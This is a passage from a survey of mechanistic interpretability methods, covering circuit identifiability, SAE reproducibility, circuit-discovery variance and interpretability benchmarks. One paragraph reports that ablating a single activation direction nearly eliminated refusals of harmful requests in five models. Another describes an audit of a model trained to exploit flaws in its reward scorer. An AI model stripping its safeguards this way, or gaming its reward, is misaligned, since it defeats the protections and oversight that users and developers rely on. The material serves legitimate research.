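3. Score each candidate answer *c* by the trace of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. When *c* = *ab*, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

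The algorithm works for any finite group. For addition modulo 113, the score becomes 2cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113) for some whole number *k*. The score is largest when *c* is the right sum. This is the Fourier method that Nanda and colleagues had already found, so the new account includes the old result as a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues had four kinds of evidence from their main network. First, its logits matched the predicted scores for two representations, called "standard" and "sign", and for no others. Those two sets of scores explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits, and removing the rest did not change the network's loss. Second, the tables that convert permutations into activations could have spanned 120 dimensions but spanned only 17, the number the two representations need. Third, the researchers could extract the matrices ρ(*ab*) from the hidden layer.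 Fourth, removing the parts the algorithm uses destroyed performance, while removing the parts they regarded as noise did no harm and often helped.

Stander and colleagues then studied the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a conflicting conclusion, that the network uses cosets. For example, the permutations that send object 1 to place 3 form a coset. If *b* sends object 1 to place 4, and *a* moves whatever is in place 4 to place 3, then *ab* sends object 1 to place 3. A network that tracks cosets can find *ab* from facts like these without general matrix multiplication.

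The two accounts are hard to separate by their outputs. A simple coset method could give candidate *c* one point for each object that *c* and *ab* send to the same place. The total is the number of objects that *abc*⁻¹ leaves in place. For any permutation, that number is 1 plus the trace of its matrix in the standard representation. The right answer gets 5 points from the coset method and 4 from the matrix method, and an answer that is wrong by a single swap gets 3 and 2. The two methods' scores differ only by a constant, which doesn't change the network's probabilities. The sign representation also has a coset description, since it records only whether a permutation takes an even or an odd number of swaps.

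The other evidence has the same weakness. A table of where each permutation sends each object contains the same 16 dimensions as the standard representation, plus a constant. A hidden layer that records where *ab* sends each object contains enough information to recover ρ(*ab*), and removing that information would ruin either method. All four kinds of evidence that Chughtai and colleagues used would therefore also fit a network that used this coset method. To tell the two methods apart, a researcher has to examine how individual neurons combine *a* and *b*.

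Even there, the difference is partly in the description. A permutation can be written as a grid of 0s and 1s showing where each object goes, and multiplying two of these grids is the same operation as following each object through both permutations.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) resolved much of the dispute by re-examining the networks' internals. It combined the two earlier accounts and included a good deal of structure that both had left unexplained. The researchers then used the new account to prove guarantees about how well particular networks perform, which worked for a large fraction of them. Many of the networks where it failed did not fit the account, so the test helped distinguish networks that fit from those that did not. Lan and colleagues describe both earlier accounts as partially correct, but hard to compare because the two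 teams had used different experimental methods.

The two older accounts were less incompatible than they had seemed, and most of the evidence that had seemed to favour one of them supported what they shared. Some networks fit neither the older accounts nor the new one, which is another reason not to assume that every network does this task the same way. Chughtai and colleagues had already found that networks trained from different random starting points use different representations.

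### Queries, candidates and errors

Disputes like this are easier to settle if both sides have said what would count as a good explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to specify three things:

- the queries that the explanation must answer, and how often each comes up (μ)
- the explanations they are willing to consider (ℰ)
- the measure of error when an explanation's answer differs from the network's (*D*).

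The score of an explanation *e* is its average error over the queries,

*L*(*e*) = E[*D*(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)], with *q* drawn from μ.

The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest *L*, again ignoring trivial differences. If even the lowest *L* is high, none of the candidates is good, which is a separate problem. Familiar measures are special cases of *L*.

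| Measure | Queries | Candidates | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | What is the property of this input? | Linear classifiers | Wrong labels |
| Circuit faithfulness | What is the output with everything outside the circuit ablated? | Parts of the network | Distance between output distributions |
| IIA | What is the output after this swap? | Placements of an algorithm's values | Wrong answers |

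In the example with two pathways, three circuits have an *L* of zero on queries about ordinary inputs. Suppose that X is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and that 20 per cent of the queries set A to 1. The circuit with B alone is wrong on these queries whenever X is 0, so its *L* is at least 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The circuit with both components still has an *L* of zero.

Adding queries can eliminate perfect explanations but can never create new ones, so using fewer queries cannot make an explanation unique. Considering fewer candidates can, but then the uniqueness comes partly from the researcher's choice of candidates. For example, Méloux and colleagues would have found a unique algorithm for the XOR network if they had considered only one.

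The framework leaves the choice of queries open, so a researcher could pick ones that suit a favourite explanation, but it does make that choice visible. When several explanations tie, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them, or at least describing the set, instead of whichever one the method happened to return. Reporting them all is practical for three circuits but much less so for 45,543 interpretations, where a researcher could at best report what they have in common.

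### What a finite experiment can settle

The framework describes which explanations would tie given unlimited data. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much data it takes to establish a claim when the explanations do not tie. It defines a certificate as a rule for deciding when to assert a claim, such that if the claim is false, the probability of asserting it is at most α.

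Consider every mechanism that would make the claim false. *D*\* measures how much information each trial provides, on average, to separate the real mechanism from the false one that resembles it most, when the researcher chooses the best mix of experiments. If *D*\* is zero, no amount of data can certify the claim. If it is positive, a certificate that is sure to succeed eventually needs on average at least

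log(1/α) / *D*\*

trials, using natural logarithms.

*D*\* can be zero, as with the claim that both A and B feed the output in the two-pathway network. If B were disconnected, the claim would be false, but the network would still give the same output on every ordinary input. If the researcher can set B to 1 while X is 0, the connected and disconnected networks give different outputs, and without noise one trial is enough to tell them apart.

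For a claim about a noisy score, the cost depends on how close the score is to the threshold. Suppose the claim is that swapping a particular set of heads succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time, and the true rate is 95 per cent. The nearest mechanism that falsifies the claim has a rate of exactly 90 per cent. The information per trial is

0.95 ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.0167,

so at α = 0.05 the researcher needs at least 3.00/0.0167, or about 180 trials. If the true rate were 91 per cent, the minimum would be about 5,200. A gap one fifth the size costs nearly thirty times as much.

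He and colleagues applied this to networks that perform equally well. They trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. For each network they found the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer, meaning that swapping the set's activations changed the output as predicted more than 90 per cent of the time. The set contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

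Similar differences appeared on the indirect object task. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five models with the same architecture, trained from different random starting points, needed two each. All six models had accuracies between 98.9 and 99.8 per cent.

This is good evidence that behaviour does not determine a circuit's size, but circuits of different sizes may still implement the same algorithm. A circuit's size depends on the success rate it is required to reach. If that threshold is 90 per cent, and the best pair of units succeeds 90.1 per cent of the time in one network and 89.9 per cent in another, the circuits will have different sizes although the networks may be almost the same. He and colleagues saw one network's circuit shrink from four units to three between two points in training, as its best set of three crossed the threshold.

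They then audited seven language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before testing each claim, they registered it along with the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims that some small set of heads was sufficient, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. For 89 per cent of these, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range.

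One example is enough to show that some set of at most two attention heads suffices, but showing that no smaller set does requires ruling out every smaller set. Ruling out sets took about 1,000 interventions for all the single heads in a model, and between 100,000 and 300,000 for all the pairs. If an audit establishes both claims, it has found the size of the smallest circuit, but there may be another circuit of the same size.

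Accepting a claim on its measured score alone is much less reliable than using a certificate. When He and colleagues scored every candidate set on 100 prompts and accepted the claim if any set passed the threshold, their false acceptance rate was 38 per cent for claims that were false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, it was still 16 per cent. When they used their certificates, they accepted none of these claims in 3,600 audits.

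### Whether one explanation is the right one

Realists hold that a network implements a particular algorithm whether or not our present evidence can single it out. Two of the cases support them. In the two-pathway network, a better experiment showed which components fed the output. In the dispute over permutations, the two teams' accounts fitted the same logits, but closer study of the networks produced a better account than either team had started with.

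The XOR network is harder for realists. Researchers knew every weight and could run any experiment on it, so the only open question was which of many accurate descriptions should count as its algorithm. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and any omission must be justified. That would eliminate many of the 85 circuits. But Sutter and colleagues' proof shows that a realist must also limit which maps between network and algorithm are allowed, and facts about the network don't determine which limit is right.

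When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose between them by their explanatory virtues, such as simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi developed criteria of this kind for mechanistic interpretability in 2025. In Bayesian terms, a virtue is a reason to give an explanation a higher prior probability, so it can justify choosing one explanation when the evidence supports several equally.

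Choosing the simplest explanation has a mixed record in the cases here. It worked reasonably well on the Pythia models, where the simpler, linear maps tracked what the model could do and the complex ones did not. In the two-pathway network, two wrong explanations were simpler than the right one. Among the XOR circuits, simplicity was not enough to settle on one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

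Breadth is another virtue in an explanation. The matrix account of permutations also covers addition modulo 113. Cosets don't help with that task because 113 is prime, so the group has no smaller groups inside it except the trivial one, which leaves no useful cosets to track. This is a reason to prefer matrices as a general theory of how networks could do group arithmetic. It is only weak evidence about a particular network trained on permutations, which might use a shortcut that works only there. The account that eventually did best was more detailed than its rivals, and the extra detail was justified because it explained structure they had left out.

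Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control the network, and they accept having several. Physicists do this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. On this view, any of the 85 XOR circuits is good enough for predicting the output. But switching a behaviour off requires knowing about all the pathways. In the two-pathway network, an engineer who believed the explanation "A alone" and removed A would see no change.

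A pragmatic standard, which accepts any explanation that works, is enough for claims that a single example can prove. One study tested whether removing a single direction from a language model's activations would stop it from refusing harmful requests. It used five models that normally refused 65 to 91 per cent of such requests. In each model, a direction was certified with 120 to 200 trials, and removing it cut refusals to at most 1.4 per cent. That is enough to conclude that these safeguards can be switched off, whether or not the direction is unique. A developer who wanted to protect a model against this tampering would also need to know whether other directions work, which the certification does not establish.

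## Reliable tools and benchmarks as measuring instruments

Two teams can report different circuits for the same behaviour just because they ran the same software with different random seeds or example sentences. Researchers therefore need to know how reliable their tools are before comparing the explanations those tools produce.

People trust a thermometer if it gives the same reading twice in the same water, reads 0 °C in melting ice and 100 °C in boiling water, and has a stated range. The first test is not enough on its own, because a thermometer stuck at 20 °C would pass it. The equivalent requirements for an interpretability tool are repeatability, accuracy on networks that researchers already understand, and a domain of validity, meaning the models, data and questions for which someone has shown that the tool gives correct answers.

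Stability is still a good place to start, because researchers can measure it without knowing the right answer. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, argue that an explanation is unlikely to be right if it changes dramatically after a small change to the data. They tested the stability of explanations on standard machine-learning methods for tables of data, not on language models. Explanations such as rankings of the most important variables were often unstable, and less stable than the predictions they were meant to explain. Models that predicted more accurately did not have more stable explanations.

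Their argument does not apply when a network contains several circuits that each compute the function. The small XOR network had 85, so a tool could return a different one every time and still be right. In such a case, instability only rules out calling any single output *the* circuit.

### Training the same sparse autoencoder twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much an SAE's random starting values matter. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 entries, on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed. Because the entries come in no particular order, they used an algorithm to pair each entry with one in the other SAE so as to maximize the average similarity. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in the encoder and the decoder,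 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

Only 42 per cent of the entries were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Training more SAEs on Pythia helped only a little. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the entries in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the entries that appeared in only one SAE had convincing labels. One such entry was for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when the entry was active. The entry matched to it in the other SAE pointed in an almost unrelated direction and had a vague label about characters inside longer words. A researcher could publish the first entry as a feature of the model, but a colleague who retrained the SAE might never find it.

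Overlap depends on the SAEs' design and training. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of active entries, overlapped less than an older type that penalises activity. Earlier studies found that more than 90 per cent of entries were shared in GPT-2, but those SAEs were smaller and of the older type. The more repeatable design is not necessarily more accurate, since TopK recovered the most features when Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of SAE on artificial data.

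Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at what kind of feature fails to reappear. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated, for each feature, the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a similar one. This share averaged about 75 per cent. The figure is not directly comparable with the 42 per cent for Pythia, because the study used a different model and layer output, and its matching rule compared only decoder directions. The average combines many features that reappeared in nearly every SAE with a smaller group that reappeared in almost none.

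The features in that smaller group were active less often, and their labels more often described fragments of words. To allow for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

The unstable features may still reflect something real. A plane can be described with many different pairs of axes, so two SAEs could learn the same plane but represent it with different axes. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked about as well on another, which supports this explanation. But these directions occupy a large region, with an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the activation space. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60 per cent of the squared length of a typical direction, so overlap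 between two runs is evidence of shared structure only if it is much higher than that.

To get repeatable features, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often, and used them to build a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

Dictionary size also affects which features an SAE finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) moved entries from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some entries added information that the smaller SAE had missed, while others could replace entries it already had. They also trained SAEs on the decoder directions of other SAEs and found that a single entry often breaks down into several. An entry for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Whether a researcher finds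 an Einstein feature therefore depends partly on the dictionary size they choose. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size to suit the task.

### How much a circuit depends on the run

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) compares circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 20 connections each and share 15, the index is 15/25, or 0.6.

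The researchers used edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variants to find circuits for three standard tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Patching every connection in a model separately takes a very long time, so EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of each patch. One refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several steps between the clean input and the corrupted one.

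They drew 100 new samples from the same examples, with replacement, and used each sample to search for a circuit. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72 per cent of their connections. When they generated new examples or reworded the prompts instead, the index was about 0.8.

Reusing old examples changed the circuits more than writing new ones did, probably because a sample drawn with replacement carries less information than a full new set. It contains only about 63 per cent of the original examples, and the rest are repeats. The figure for rewording also excludes the verb-agreement task, whose prompts were too simple to reword.

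Some of this variation comes from the network and the rest from the tool. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small by exact patching, the effect varied between inputs by about half its average size. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching (EAP), the variation was often larger than the average.

Settings mattered even more than data. On a task where the model is given a year and must complete a later one, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama model, sharing only three. Yet each circuit's answers differed from the full model's on only about 20 per cent of prompts. This looks like the overdetermination in the two-pathway network. On indirect object identification, two other versions found circuits of 6 and 9 connections, sharing just one. Each circuit's answers differed from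 the full model's on 69 per cent of prompts, so neither was a good explanation and their mismatch is less surprising.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. The index treats every connection as equally important, so a circuit with a stable core could fail because its peripheral connections vary. They also point out that instability does not prove that several explanations fit equally well, since better estimates or more data might reduce it.

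Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish variation that better tools could remove from variation that tools should report. They say their new method, CEAP, makes circuits much more consistent when the data are resampled. But they found that rewording a prompt still changes the circuit, because different templates tend to activate different circuits in the model. A tool that returns a new circuit for a new template is therefore working correctly, and it would be a mistake to present the circuit for one template as the model's circuit for the whole task.

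### Networks with known answers

In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried their field's methods on a microprocessor used in some early games consoles, a chip whose design is fully understood. In a simulation, removing single transistors stopped some video games and not others. Every game uses the same general-purpose circuits, but a researcher who knew nothing about the chip might have concluded that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. The experiment was repeatable, so the mistake could be recognized only by knowing the chip's design.

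Interpretability researchers have built networks that allow the same check. Tracr, which researchers at DeepMind released in 2023, turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The programmer writes in a small language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can do, and Tracr builds the parts that carry out each step. The program determines the whole network, so the circuit is known completely. But these networks differ from trained ones. For example, each variable has its own dimensions, so a tool never has to separate concepts that share neurons.

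InterpBench, from 2024, uses networks trained to contain a chosen circuit. Gupta and colleagues apply interchange interventions during training, swapping internal values and penalising the network whenever its output differs from what the chosen algorithm predicts. They also penalise it when components outside the intended circuit affect the output. Because the weights come from training, they are more realistic than Tracr's.

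Since 2025, researchers have also tested whole audits on models with planted behaviours. In one test at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, using SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth, which could only chat with the model, failed. Unlike InterpBench, such a test can grade an auditor's conclusion but not a circuit, because the researchers know what they trained the model to do but not which components do it.

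When the circuit is known, grading a tool's output is simple. Suppose the circuit has 20 connections and the tool returns 25, of which 15 are right. Its recall is 75 per cent (15 of 20) and its precision is 60 per cent (15 of 25). Someone who trusted this output would miss 5 real connections and believe in 10 that play no part in the circuit.

Overall accuracy would hide these errors. If the network has 1,000 possible connections, the tool has classified 98.5 per cent of them correctly, but a tool that returned no connections would score 98 per cent.

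### What a score is evidence for

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea because nobody can observe intelligence or personality directly. Language model benchmarks for "reasoning" or "safety" have the same problem.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to by comparing how 56 of them rank 53 models. Benchmarks of the same concept should rank the models more similarly than benchmarks of different concepts. BBQ, a set of questions meant to measure social bias, failed this test when scored by accuracy. Its ranking was closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks, so a model might do well on it by reasoning well, even if it is biased.

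Many papers introduce a benchmark without evidence that it measures what it is claimed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Of these papers, 53.4 per cent gave such evidence, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Strictly, however, a benchmark is not valid or invalid in itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adopt the view that validity belongs to the inference someone draws from a score. They write the inference as

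*M* ∧ *A* → *I*,

where *M* is the measurement, *A* the extra assumptions and *I* the conclusion. The same measurement can support one conclusion and not another, because the conclusions need different assumptions. A high label score for an SAE entry supports the conclusion that the label predicts when the entry is active. To conclude that the model learned the concept, a researcher must also assume that an untrained network would score lower, and the experiments on random transformers showed that this can be false.

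On the rival view, validity is a property of the instrument, which is valid if the thing being measured causes the score to vary. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the two views compatible, with one defining validity and the other describing how to establish it. The rival view suggests a useful way to test interpretability tools, which is to remove the measured property, as a null model does, and see whether the score falls.

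Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the intended conclusion, listing the assumptions it needs, gathering evidence for and against each assumption, and narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Even the modest conclusion that a tool would score about as well on new examples of the same kind needs three assumptions: the test examples had no influence on the tool, they are independent draws from the population of interest, and there are enough of them.

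### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a common test for interpretability methods. It covers indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and a small network built in the style of InterpBench. Anyone can submit a method to the two public leaderboards, which score it on examples its developers cannot see.

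The circuit track tests whether a method finds the connections that matter for a task. Let *m* be the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to a matched, altered prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a network *N* is

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

where ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A circuit that does no better than the fully ablated network scores 0, and one that matches the full network scores 1.

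A method could look good at one convenient circuit size, so the benchmark tests circuits containing from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the connections and plots *f* against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. Suppose *f* is 0.5 for all circuits up to half the network and 1.5 for all larger ones. The CPR is a respectable 1.0 because the two errors cancel out, but the CMD is 0.5. CPR is therefore better for finding components that help the model answer correctly, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task.

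Both areas weight all circuit sizes equally, with size measured as a share of the network's connections. Circuits with up to 1 per cent of the connections therefore account for about 1 per cent of the score, and half the score comes from circuits with more than half the connections. People can study only small circuits in detail, so a good CMD is weak evidence that a method finds circuits that people can understand.

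EAP-IG performed best on average. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, its CMD was 0.03, against 0.75 for randomly chosen connections. Exact patching of each connection did not always do better than this approximation. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, and they note that it tests connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many are removed together. Methods did better when they ablated connections the same way as the benchmark, so part of the score reflects how closely a method's ablation matches the benchmark's.

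The other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores an intermediate value of an algorithm proposed by the researcher. In addition, for example, the algorithm carries a 1 for 17 + 25 but nothing for 30 + 47. If a method has found where the model stores the carried digit, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score, called interchange-intervention accuracy, is how often such swaps produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

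Distributed alignment search did best, as one might expect, because it learns its directions from the proposed algorithm. The most discussed comparison was between SAE features and the ordinary dimensions of the activations. For both, the researchers trained a mask to select which features or dimensions to swap, so the selection method was the same. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers.

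| Method | Answer's position, colour questions (Gemma) | Answer's position, science questions (Llama) | Continent of a city (Gemma) | Carried digit (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 79 | 74 | 75 | 52 |
| Mask over ordinary dimensions | 56 | 69 | 63 | 52 |
| Mask over SAE features | 48 | 55 | 64 | 41 |
| Swapping the whole activation | 43 | 47 | 48 | 35 |

SAE features did no better than ordinary dimensions, except by about a point in a few cases. This is good evidence against using these SAEs to locate a concept the researcher has already specified, but it is weak evidence about their other main use, finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Mueller and colleagues used published SAEs, and dictionaries vary with seed and size, so others might have scored somewhat differently.

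When a benchmark uses natural models, nobody knows for certain which algorithm the model uses, so a low score may be the fault of either the tool or the proposed algorithm. In Gemma, for example, every method scored at about chance when tested on the carried digit in addition. The methods may have failed to find the value, perhaps because the model stores it in a non-linear form, or Gemma may add numbers without carrying at all.

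Later in 2025, four teams entered a competition based on the benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that combining the scores of several circuit methods helped, as did dropping connections whose effect changed sign from one sample to another. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small there was little room for improvement, and the best entries lowered the CMD from 0.03 to 0.02. No entry was best in every case. The one that dropped inconsistent connections scored 0.45 on the colour questions in Llama, far worse than the 0.13 and 0.14 of the two versions of EAP-IG.

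Researchers have continued to use and extend these tests in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the circuit track to compare RelP, another gradient-based method, with existing methods on Llama 3.1. Because the benchmark is shared, the comparison can use published scores instead of rerunning every method. The circuit track grades how well a method locates a circuit, but it does not grade explanations of the circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) addresses this gap with a test, built on InterpBench, of whether AI agents can explain what each component of a circuit does. InterpBench's networks contain planted algorithms, so the explanations can be checked against known answers.

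### Whether success on built networks carries over

The argument for built networks is that a researcher can check a tool's output against the network's known mechanism. With an ordinary model, the researcher has to worry about null models, side effects, rival explanations and the choice of metric, and may never learn which of them caused an error. With a built network, the remaining doubt is whether the network is realistic enough, and better training methods can reduce that doubt.

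Training a network realistically does not guarantee that it learns the intended algorithm, but forcing it to learn that algorithm may produce a network unlike any that ordinary training produces. Improving a tool's score on InterpBench may therefore only make it better at finding circuits that Gupta and colleagues' training method creates, whereas improving a model's score on a mathematics test usually makes it better at that kind of mathematics.

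MIB provides some evidence because it scores the same methods on a built network and on natural ones. The table gives results for indirect object identification in both kinds of network. The AUROC measures how well a method ranks real connections above false ones.

| Method | Built network, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations version | 0.81 | 0.03 |
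| EAP-IG, inputs version | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact patching came first on GPT-2 and last on the built network, where it did worse than chance. Information flow routes, which score a connection by how similar one component's output is to the next one's input, tied with a version of EAP-IG on the built network but did much worse on GPT-2. For the ten variants tested on both, the correlation between the two rankings is about −0.1, and leaving out exact patching raises it to only about 0.3.

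If both scores measured the same ability to find circuits, the rankings should have agreed more closely. The GPT-2 scores could be the misleading ones, because a method can reproduce GPT-2's answers with connections that GPT-2 does not normally rely on, and CMD would not penalise it. There was also only one built network, and random scores got 0.44 on it instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Still, the results suggest that the best tool on a built network may not be the best one for a real model.

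Networks built with a known circuit are more useful for exposing particular faults. If a tool reports ten false connections in one, its developers can find out why and check whether the cause also exists in ordinary models. Miller and colleagues, for example, traced three methods' apparent errors on a tiny transformer to a mismatched answer key.

Success supports only a narrow conclusion, so a tool needs a stated domain of validity. For EAP-IG, the natural-model results support roughly the claim that, in models of up to 8 billion parameters and on a few short tasks, it finds circuits that largely reproduce the model's preference between two given answers. An auditor who wants to know why a much larger model misled a user over a long conversation is outside that domain in every respect. EAP-IG might still work there, but the auditor would need new evidence, such as results from a model of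 similar size with a planted tendency to mislead.

### Optimising for the benchmark

Unlike a thermometer, a benchmark can become less accurate when people want high scores, because researchers use those scores to decide which methods to develop and publish.

A method can top a benchmark by chance. The hidden test set for MIB's colour questions has 50 items. If the questions are independent, a method with a true accuracy of 75 per cent will typically score about 6 percentage points too high or too low. If 20 methods all have this true accuracy and their errors are independent, the best score among them will average about 86 per cent, and the developers of the top method may believe they have made an 11-point improvement. Methods tested on the same questions tend to make similar errors, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

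Hiding the test examples stops developers from fitting them directly, but developers can still submit many versions of a tool and keep whichever does best, learning a little about the hidden examples from each score they see. The test data then violate the first of Freiesleben and Zezulka's assumptions, that the data had no influence on the tool. Some influence is tolerable, but reliable conclusions may then require a much larger test set.

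Even with unlimited test data, a method can improve its score without describing the model better. The highest CPR in the 2025 competition on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small was 2.43. The full network has an *f* of 1, so these circuits, averaged over sizes, preferred the right answer more than twice as strongly as GPT-2 does. CPR rewards finding components that favour the right answer, and the method did this well. But a circuit that exaggerates the model's behaviour describes it poorly, so the highest CPR here does not indicate the best explanation of GPT-2.

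The track for locating values has a similar weakness. Arad and colleagues report substantial gains from methods that use non-linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues had already found that a flexible enough map can score 100 per cent even on a network with random weights. A rising score could mean that researchers are getting better at finding where a model stores a value, or that their maps are doing more of the computation themselves. MIB's hidden examples for indirect object identification use new names, which should detect maps that have only memorised facts about familiar names. Its published baselines for this track do not include a random network, and adding one would help distinguish between the two explanations.

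Mueller and colleagues warn that studying the same tasks repeatedly can lead to progress that holds only for those tasks, and suggest checking whether results hold on new models and tasks. They chose two of their benchmark's four tasks because researchers had already studied them extensively, and the other two because researchers had not. The second pair will also become well studied as more people use the benchmark.

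## Causal claims from theory and from controlled training experiments

Researchers can edit activations to support a causal claim about a network that learned its own mechanism. They can also derive what the network must do from its weights or architecture and check whether it does, or change how networks are trained and compare the results.

### From a trigonometric identity to the weights

Nanda, Chan and colleagues took the first approach further than most in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also got nearly all the others right.

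Suppose the number *a* sits on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. Adding numbers then means adding angles, and going past a full circle has the same effect as subtracting 113. If the network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, it can add two angles by multiplication:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

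sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

A third identity gives a score for each candidate answer *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*).

With a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998, so a little noise would cause mistakes. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

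An algorithm this specific limits what the weights and activations can look like.

| Part of the network | What the algorithm requires | What Nanda and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Waves at a few frequencies | 6 of 56 frequencies stand out, and later layers use 5 |
| Map from MLP neurons to logits | Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency | Ten directions leave out less than 0.55% of the map's size |
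| Neuron activity along those directions | Multiples of cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) or sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) | 93 to 98% of the variance explained |
| Logits | Weighted sums of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) | 95% of the variance explained |

The third row is the most persuasive. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14, the neurons' activity was about 44.6 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − 43.6 sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*). The identity requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and the measurement does not impose this relation. These directions also come from the weights that turn neuron activity into logits, so the network uses them in the next step of its computation, whereas it may not use a direction found by a probe.

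The ablation results matched the analysis of the weights. Removing the ten directions raised the loss, the error that training minimises, from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 that would result from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers. Removing all but the five frequencies from the logits lowered the loss by 70 per cent.

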